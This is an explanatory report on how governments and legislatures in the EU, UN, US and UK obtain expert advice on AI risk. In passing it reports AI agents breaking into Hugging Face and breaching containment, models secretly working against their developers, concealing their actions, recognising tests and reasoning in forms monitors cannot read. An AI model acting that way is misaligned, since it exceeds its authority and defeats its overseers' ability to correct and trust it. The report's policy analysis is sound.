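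The European Union relies on legal powers more than on voluntary agreements. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules with advice from a panel of independent scientists.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the EU's scientific panel on AI works. Experts apply through an open call, and the Commission appoints up to 60 of them for renewable two-year terms. The panel must include at least one expert from each EU country, and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if a suitable candidate applies. None of these countries can have more than three. Up to a fifth of the seats can go to people from other countries.

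The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics. Foreign candidates, including Bengio, who is Canadian, filled 11 of the 12 seats open to them. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher who studies global risks from technology.

During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. Former employees of these companies can serve, and one member, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024.

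The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an unofficial guide to the law. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

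Panel members can draft an alert without a request from the AI Office, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand information, evaluate the model, ask the developer for changes, or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the office can get more time by asking for more details.

The rules make an alert harder to issue than this suggests. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so anyone who drafts an alert on their own initiative apparently works unpaid. To see company documents, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office must then agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task may read what the company sends, so most of those voting on an alert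 would have to rely on a few colleagues' account of the evidence.

The Commission had planned to rely on these alerts from August 2025 until it gained full enforcement powers a year later, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that period.

No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 25 November, mentions none, though it might omit a confidential alert.

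The hacking incidents of summer 2026 were the most obvious occasion for an alert, but the AI Office already knew about them. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 29 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every containment breach by a model, whether the EU was affected, and what they changed as a result.

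Helping to write those questions may well have achieved more than an alert would have. But the panel can only help in this way when the AI Office wants it to, and an alert matters most when the office has missed a danger or is reluctant to act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents also raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the AI Office might have no power to act on an alert from the panel about such a model.

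### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two international groups of experts assess research instead of testing models themselves. One writes the International AI Safety Report, the source of the term "evidence dilemma". Bengio chairs it, and the UK institute provides the secretariat. More than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate members of its Expert Advisory Panel. A team of researchers writes the draft. The advisory panel and outside reviewers, some from AI companies, comment on it, and Bengio and the writers decide what to change.

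Governments can therefore choose many of the people who comment, but they don't control the text. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports line by line. This approval process gives them a reason to accept the findings later, but also lets them bargain over the wording.

The report recommends no policies, but its advisers may recommend them under their own names. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, Antonio Krüger, who heads that German research centre and sits on the report's advisory panel, called for a German AI safety institute. The writers have tried to keep up with the technology by publishing two short updates between the first and second annual reports.

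The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader scope, covering both the opportunities and the risks of non-military AI. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call for its 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The UN secretary-general proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years from 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The United States voted against the appointments. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

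Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel, so if a minister hears the same warning from all three, those are not three independent opinions.

The UN panel's independence from companies is in dispute. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds, whereas the EU's rules would exclude anyone on an AI developer's payroll. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argued that neither the panel's first report, in July 2026, nor its organising documents explained how the panel secured its independence from industry or states.

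Part of the problem dates from the panel's founding, when governments could not agree on detailed principles and did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

There is a reasonable case for including company researchers, since they may have worked with systems that academics have never seen. The case is weaker when the panel has to judge a company's conduct, because its members could include employees of that company or a rival. The panel faced such a task in its first thematic brief, on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

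*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the UN Scientific Panel on AI, states bluntly that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings. The brief's frankness is some evidence against the fear that private-sector members would prevent the panel from criticising a company, though one document does not settle the question of conflicts of interest.

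### Whether testers can be both informed and blunt

The five bodies differ most in what they can see and what they have to disclose.

| Body | Independence | Access to company information | Speed | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff who answer to ministers | Unreleased models, if companies agree | Can report before a model's release | No legal duty to publish |
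| CAISI | Government staff; no permanent legal basis | Unreleased models, often without safeguards, if companies agree | Can report before a model's release | No known duty to publish |
| EU scientific panel | Members may not work for AI providers | Company documents, if the AI Office approves | AI Office has two weeks to handle a complete alert | May issue alerts but does not have to |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers; writers control the text | Mostly published research | Yearly, with some shorter updates | Publishes its full assessment |
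| UN scientific panel | General Assembly appoints members; some come from the private sector | No power to demand it | Yearly; first brief came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach | Must publish an annual report |

The UK institute and CAISI have the most access, but they depend on the companies' permission, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they say. A tester who publishes a damning result may get less time with the next model, or no access at all. The company doesn't need to threaten this, because the tester can foresee it. An institute in that position might soften its wording or tell only ministers. CAISI has an additional conflict because the US government has also made it the AI industry's main point of contact for testing and research, so it has to maintain good relations with the companies whose products it judges.

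Little public evidence suggests that testers soften their findings. In the best-known dispute over access, in September 2026, the pressure reportedly came from the White House, not from a company punishing the UK institute for criticism. The institute's directors also sent Burnham an alarming letter while they still depended on the companies they were writing about. But this is weak evidence that testers don't soften their findings, because outsiders rarely see draft reports and so can't tell whether anyone toned them down.

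Experts without inside access to AI models can speak bluntly, but they may be wrong because they can usually test only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on. They may miss a dangerous ability or raise an alarm about a weakness that the company has already fixed. Officials who have acted on a false alarm are likely to doubt the next warning. For a minister who needs to know what an unreleased model can do, a cautious report from someone who has tested it is probably more useful than a frank one from someone who hasn't. Frank outsiders are more useful for judging whether a company should be building the model at all.

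A legal right of access would ease this conflict, because a tester who can't lose access has less reason to hold back. The EU comes closest to granting one. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, fine it for misleading answers, evaluate its models and appoint members of the scientific panel to do so. But the EU has not built a testing institute on the scale of Britain's. In November 2026 Finland and Estonia told other EU governments that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, relaying a Politico report. Hungary had asked in October for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, chosen before the next incident.

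## How legislatures hear from experts

Testing institutes work for ministers, so legislators usually have to find their own experts. Members of the US Congress do this in at least seven ways.

| Format | Who picks the experts | Time for one member's questions | Public record | What staff keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | The committee chair; the minority party usually gets at least one witness | About five minutes a round | Video, written statements and later a printed transcript | The full record, with written answers to later questions |
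| Written evidence | Experts volunteer, or a member writes to them | None in person | Committees usually publish it | The documents |
| Informal roundtable | The members who organise it | Flexible | Varies; often press reports or video | Notes and handouts |
| Closed briefing | The host | Whatever the host allows | Usually none | Notes and slides |
| Classified briefing | The agency or company that gives it, with the committee | Flexible | None | Notes that must stay in a secure room |
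| In-house research office | The office's own staff | Members and aides can call back for months | A report, or a confidential memo | The report and a person to ring |
| Specialist on staff | The member's office, often from a fellowship's candidates | Daily, usually for a year | Almost none | The specialist's knowledge, until they leave |

### Public hearings and written evidence

On 30 September 2026 a subcommittee of the US Senate's homeland security committee held a public hearing on "rogue" AI agents, prompted largely by the Hugging Face breach. The subcommittee's chair, the Republican Josh Hawley, had already sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the breach (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Altman declined the subcommittee's invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From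 Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Witnesses get about five minutes for an opening statement and can submit a longer one in writing. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is the short version of one witness's statement. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a research nonprofit, explained how people could lose control of AI. Companies are training AI systems to do AI research. If they succeed, people will depend on the systems' own explanations of what is happening, while the systems get better at recognising tests and hiding misbehaviour. He guessed there was a 50% chance that companies would automate the research by the end of 2028. He wanted them to use perhaps 10% of their computing power for AI research, down from about half.

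That covers most of the core structure of a risk in five minutes, but the senators' reported questions were mainly about policy. Hawley asked why developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems cause. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

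Gallego also had the most informative exchange. He asked Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. Asked about monitoring such systems, he said that nobody had a reliable solution and that training other models to translate seemed "very brittle". A member who sticks to one subject can find out in five minutes that a safeguard is failing, but that is too little time to examine a disputed forecast such as Kokotajlo's.

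The chair's choice of witnesses also affects which disagreements members hear. Three of the five witnesses Liu quotes run organisations that study loss of control, and Altman was not there to answer them. Kurt Gaudette, from the industrial security company Dragos, gave a more limited warning that AI was mostly making attacks faster and easier, not producing new kinds. An AI system had helped an attacker try thousands of password combinations at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

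The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). But it left a record, which can become more useful with time. For example, the printed proceedings of a hearing on 25 July 2023 show that Dario Amodei told senators there was a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023). Those years have passed, so anyone can now compare his warning with events.

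Committees of the UK House of Commons usually start an inquiry by inviting written evidence from anyone. Experts can then explain their methods and sources at greater length than in a hearing, and critics can read the published submissions. Members seldom read them all, so they rely heavily on staff summaries. The government normally has two months to reply to the committee's final report, and members can follow up on that reply.

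### Roundtables and private briefings

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. According to AP, members raised pornographic deepfakes, federal workers' use of chatbots, the war with Iran and the climate. Eric Burlison, a Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

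Another Republican, Eli Crane, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he wanted the government to fund safety research. AP's account does not include his reasons. Crane had asked only what the panelists believed, and might have learned more by asking what would have to go wrong and what would stop it.

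In April, AI companies also gave classified briefings to committee staff, though little about those sessions is public. In a classified briefing, a company can describe a weakness that attackers could exploit, and staff can question it for much longer than five minutes. But staff cannot carry classified notes back to their desks, discuss them with colleagues who lack clearance, or ask an uncleared outside expert whether the company left something out.

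Bernie Sanders alone hosted the private Senate briefing of 16 September and chose its speakers, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. According to Stan, nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Curi reported that Sanders had set aside one hour. If the three speakers took ten minutes each and 15 members came, each member would have had two minutes for a question and its answer.

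Sanders invited both parties to the briefing, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. Senator John Kennedy was the only Republican, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a Korean report based on NBC News. A voluntary briefing mostly attracts people who already want to hear the experts, while a hearing at least puts the same witnesses in front of committee members from both parties.

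The members' questions are not on record, but some members spoke afterwards. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, thought people were in the last few minutes in which they could meaningfully control AI agents. Kennedy argued that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention, and doubted that Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. After a closed briefing on AI in 2023, he had been hesitant to regulate it at all, according to NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI*. The Hugging Face breach happened in between, so briefings may have had little to do with his change of view.

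Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Kennedy introduced a request for the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a separate "kill switch" bill meant to keep AI agents from escaping human control. One Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it by objecting.

### The AI Insight Forums of 2023

The Senate had held a much larger series of closed meetings three years earlier. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues formed the Senate AI Working Group because AI did not fit within any one committee's remit. In the summer of 2023 they held three briefings for senators, one of which was the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. That autumn they held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts.

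The organisers chose the guests for the first forum, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other company heads, along with union and civil rights leaders. Senators could only submit questions in writing. Chuck Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and they all raised their hands. That made a good news story, but senators would have learned more by asking each guest which rules they would accept.

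The eighth forum, in December, covered "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who take the danger seriously, and Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic. In principle, this was a better test of the argument than either Senate session of September 2026, because it brought together people who disagreed.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that holding the Senate's hearings in private did lasting damage. Both work on AI policy at a campaign group, and in June 2023 they had asked Schumer to hold public hearings instead. They note that the Senate never released a comprehensive record, and that the working group's final report focused on funding and included little about guardrails. They also argue that later bills failed partly because the closed hearings left the press and public unable to understand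 the proposals. That last claim is hard to establish, because Senate Republicans had left negotiations, according to Schumer, and many bills fail even after public hearings.

Schumer's office posted many guests' written statements, but the record lacks the senators' questions and the guests' replies to one another. The forums gave senators the chance to hear from dozens of researchers, but they don't seem to have left a deep impression. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, the policy adviser Sam Silverman said that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

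### Whether closed sessions are franker

The evidence that members ask franker questions in closed sessions is weak. At a roundtable with reporters present, Crane asked about human destruction, and Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place. The 2023 forum restricted questions even though it was closed. People who favour closed sessions argue that members can admit ignorance there and that experts can speak without fear of headlines. Some of this is surely true, and nobody should explain on television how to build a weapon.

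Outsiders also have trouble establishing what happened in a closed session. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports that Hinton told lawmakers they had "maybe a year" to control AI. SBS reports that he gave that figure after the briefing. The difference matters because senators could have asked him what he expected to happen at the end of the year only if he gave the figure during the briefing.

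Those who attend a briefing may also disagree about it. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing* reports that after a classified briefing on defence strategy in September 2026, one Republican senator called it "dodge and punt" and another said that it had "answered all my questions". The committee's chairman would not discuss it. The briefing was not about AI, but members' accounts of closed AI sessions are just as hard to check.

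Private access may also make powerful people less willing to appear in public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declined to testify at an AI hearing on 11 June 2026 and then had a private dinner with Republican senators, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that he and Altman were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, in late July. Two months later, Altman declined to appear at Hawley's hearing.

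Congress already has a format that avoids part of this trade-off. In a transcribed interview, investigators question a witness in private, often for hours, while a stenographer records every word. The committee can later publish the transcript with any secrets removed. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that three House committees had arranged such an interview with Huang for 1 December, about Nvidia and export controls. Committees mostly use these interviews to investigate wrongdoing, but they would also suit technical briefings.

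### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own office for studying technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the OTA in 1972, after disputes over a supersonic airliner and missile defence in which members had struggled to check what the executive branch told them. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board. When a committee requested a study and the board approved it, OTA staff spent a year or two on it, advised by a panel of outside experts and interested groups. The report set out policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one.

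OTA's 1979 study *The Effects of Nuclear War* shows what this could achieve. Senators had asked OTA to explain the abstract numbers of nuclear strategy in terms they could understand. The staff started with an attack on a single city, using Detroit and Leningrad as examples, and worked up through strikes on oil refineries and missile bases to all-out war. They warned that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those they had estimated. A senator who read the study would have learned how the harm spreads as well as how many people might die.

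In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, wrote in a paper for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that a near-perfect missile defence in space was too remote a prospect to guide policy. Supporters of President Reagan's plan for such a defence attacked the paper, and some Republicans came to see the office as partisan.

Republicans won the House and Senate in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 200 staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. Its opponents argued that its studies arrived too late to affect votes and members could get similar work from the National Academies or universities. Amo Houghton, a Republican, persuaded the House to vote to save it, but the final budget ended its funding and it closed in September 1995.

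The complaint about speed was fair, but closing the office saved only about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the closure. Congress also lost the informal help that OTA staff gave committees between reports. It never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million for this, but the final budget did not include the money.

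Other offices do some of OTA's old work. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of Congress in confidence, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, set up a science and technology team. A board of members from both parties chose OTA's studies, which gave its work some political backing, but neither of these offices has such a board for its technology studies.

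### Britain's parliamentary science office

British parliamentarians who admired OTA founded the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989. Donations funded it at first, but Parliament later took over the cost and made the office permanent in 2001. A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees it.

POST is best known for its "POSTnotes", briefings of about four pages. An adviser or a visiting fellow interviews researchers, officials, companies and campaigners, writes a draft and sends it to outside reviewers. The finished note is public and makes no recommendations. A busy member can read one before a debate, which was rarely possible with an OTA report.

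POST's small size has probably helped it survive, but it also limits what it can do. It mostly summarises published research, whereas OTA had the staff to do substantial analysis of its own. POST also can't make an AI company hand over test results. An MP can therefore learn from POST how experts think an AI system might escape control, but not whether the newest model is close to doing so.

### Specialists on staff, and who pays them

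The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, typically for a year. A fellowship programme or scientific society usually pays them, and the office of the member of Congress chooses them and directs their work. Fellows can explain a paper on the day it comes out, help draft a bill, and write the questions a senator asks at a hearing. Members get more time with a specialist this way than through any other format, but the public learns the least about what the specialist advised.

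In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded by Open Philanthropy, had placed AI fellows in influential congressional offices. Critics argued that the fellows steered members' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that licensing rules meant to prevent catastrophe would protect large developers, including Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy had close personal ties.

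Defenders replied that Horizon did not choose fellows for their opinions or tell them what to advise, and that members' offices could ignore their advice or dismiss them. Industry pays for specialists too. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had helped fund AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices. AAAS said the companies had no part in choosing the fellows.

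The reply covers direct instructions but not selection. A programme about the risks of new technology attracts people who already worry about them, and fellows may hope for a later job funded by the same donors. Nobody appears to have compared bills or questions from offices with and without such fellows, so the size of any bias is unknown. Removing the fellows would leave many members more dependent on lobbyists. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for the posts itself, or make it easier to judge by publishing who funds each fellow and which subjects the fellow works on.

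### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of the US Congress from 3 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Their committee chairs will pick most witnesses and gain the power to subpoena people who decline an invitation.

The most direct proposal for hearing from experts is a House select committee on AI with subpoena power. Two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, began pressing for it before the election, and the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it (LaCasse). Gallego proposed something similar for the Senate. Lieu's position in the party should help. He was already one of its House leaders, and in November his colleagues picked him for the 2027 leadership team (Williams, 2026, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*). But Democrats on committees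 that already cover AI may resist losing some of their jurisdiction. The House will probably settle the matter in the rules it adopts in January.

Other plans are less specific. Zoe Lofgren, who is expected to chair the House science committee, named AI, quantum technology and fusion as priorities for legislation, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Hickok and Rotenberg want the next Senate majority leader to commit to early public hearings with independent scientists as well as workers, teachers and parents.

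Hendrix and Jackson keep a running list of the technology investigations that members have promised. In late November its newest entries were about Nvidia, which members suspected of breaching export controls. They were also angry that the company had reinstated Huang. Investigators have an obvious place to start when they suspect a named company of an offence, but to investigate loss of control they must learn how a harm might happen before it does. A select committee could give a few members time to learn this. But House select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, and they expire after two years unless the House renews them, so specialist staff may leave just as they have learned the subject.

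## Experts who come uninvited, and how their access compares with industry's

Governments have received many warnings about catastrophic technology that they didn't ask for. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed an unsolicited letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. People worried about AI now approach legislators they have never met, publish open letters and resign publicly. Anyone can do this, but officials don't have to give them any time, whereas large companies can usually get a meeting.

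### ControlAI's briefings

In late 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group that seeks a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), started contacting British parliamentarians its staff had never met. García Martínez of ControlAI writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for members with an interest in AI, but that was slow, and cold approaches worked better than she expected. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, so an office rarely has anyone free to study AI. By her estimate, 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots now and then.

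A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement on extinction and hands over the list of signatories, because she doesn't expect parliamentarians to take a campaigner's word for it. She then explains that developers train an AI system on data rather than writing its abilities line by line, and that they can't fully explain the result. To show how this can go wrong, she cites an experiment by Apollo Research in which AI models secretly worked against their developers' wishes. She points out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to prove their products safe first. She also brings press articles and cites a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted the same rule for AI. Finally, she asks the parliamentarian to support a campaign statement.

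A conversation of this length can uncover an assumption that would go unnoticed in five minutes of questions. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. She suggests asking in reply whether boards always manage to prevent harm.

García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the total, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

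### What the signatures count

Signatories sign a four-sentence statement. The first sentence notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The next two say that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, but that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The last calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. None mentions a ban, so signing does not mean supporting one, which is ControlAI's main aim, though García Martínez reports that a growing number of parliamentarians now call for a ban. She also treats signing as evidence that a person understands the issue, which is doubtful because the first sentence only reports what other people have said.

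By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, although several MPs and staffers had told ControlAI that nobody would. The count comes from a favourable assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff founded. They disclosed these ties, and also that ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. They concluded that funding more of ControlAI's briefings was among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

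In May 2025 García Martínez reported that about one in three of the lawmakers she had met went on to sign. A year later, lgonza and a co-author put the rate at 48.5%. The later figure covers only politicians who had a meeting and had not supported the campaign before it, so it excludes those who signed by email or before the meeting started, and those who ignored or declined the invitation. People who accept a briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the message than their colleagues, so the rate is a poor guide to how the rest of Parliament would respond.

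Some of the increase may have come through existing supporters. García Martínez found that once the campaign had 40 or 50 of them, they began introducing colleagues, who were more willing to join a list with familiar names on it. A rate of 48.5% across the campaign's roughly 160 meetings would yield only about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 probably signed in some other way.

The assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. That ranking depends on who counts as a recruit. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after 16 months, and the rest of its 125 recruits were peers and members of devolved legislatures. But the People's Pledge had a famous cause and well-connected leaders, while ControlAI started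 with about three people working on the campaign and no contacts in Parliament. The 16 months are counted from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would make it 20 months.

Some parliamentarians have done more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled an amendment he had drafted with the group's input to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it when the assessment appeared.

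### Who meets ministers

ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but it mostly meets backbenchers, who cannot make policy. AI companies focus on ministers. Using government records, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry from October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

The authors warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two sides were trying to meet different people. The 530 meetings were also spread across more than 50 organisations, roughly ten each, while ControlAI is a single group. It is fairer to compare all the visitors to one department. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, the authors found 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for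 everyone outside industry combined.

The authors have ties to ControlAI, but the Guardian, which has none, found a similar imbalance. It examined two years of ministers' meetings up to October 2025, as Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported in Arabic. Technology companies and their lobby groups attended at least 639 meetings, and campaigners for children's safety online attended 75. The government defended regular contact with technology companies as vital for economic growth and better public services.

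The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption looked at a single policy, the "AI growth zones" where the government wants companies to build data centres. It sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026). Ministers and the most senior officials working on the policy had met 137 businesses, some several times, but only two community groups and no environmental organisations. The few meetings with civil society took place days before the launch, too late to affect the policy.

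| Who counted | Period | Industry | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| lgonza and co-author | October 2024 to December 2025 | At least 530 ministerial meetings on AI | About one with ControlAI |
| The Guardian | Two years to October 2025 | At least 639 ministerial meetings | 75 with child-safety campaigners |
| Spotlight on Corruption | July 2024 to June 2026 | 137 businesses | Two community groups, no environmental groups |

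The gap probably isn't just due to how campaigners count, but these figures cover meetings about AI or technology in general, many of which must have been about investment, planning permission or copyright. Nobody appears to have counted how often ministers discuss catastrophic risk, or with whom.

Contact is also growing quickly. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) reports 42 AI-related lobbying contacts in 2022 and about 11 times as many in 2025. The count covers UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament.

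### The July 2026 letter

Warnings also come from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter to the US government. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Meta declined to comment. The number of signatories later reached at least 1,293.

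According to the short text of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the systems. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for doing so.

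They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. An official who read only the news story would have thought the request more drastic than it was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because people could sign it without agreeing that a slowdown was needed now, or on how bad the danger was. This helped attract signatures, but it also means that the total is a poor measure of how many signatories fear extinction. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, wrote in a comment quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* that the plan would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things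 worse".

The US government does not appear to have replied to the letter directly, but Sam Altman was due to meet senior White House officials the same week. In September Amodei went further and published an essay urging companies to agree on a slower pace. President Trump rejected the idea and called efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that only China would welcome.

Amodei had also asked for a limited exemption from competition law so the companies could cooperate, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*. The request follows from the letter's argument, because rivals who agree to slow down together could otherwise break the law. But an agreement among the leading companies might also protect them from competitors, and officials would have to judge its terms with advice largely from those companies.

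### Jacob Coxon's resignation

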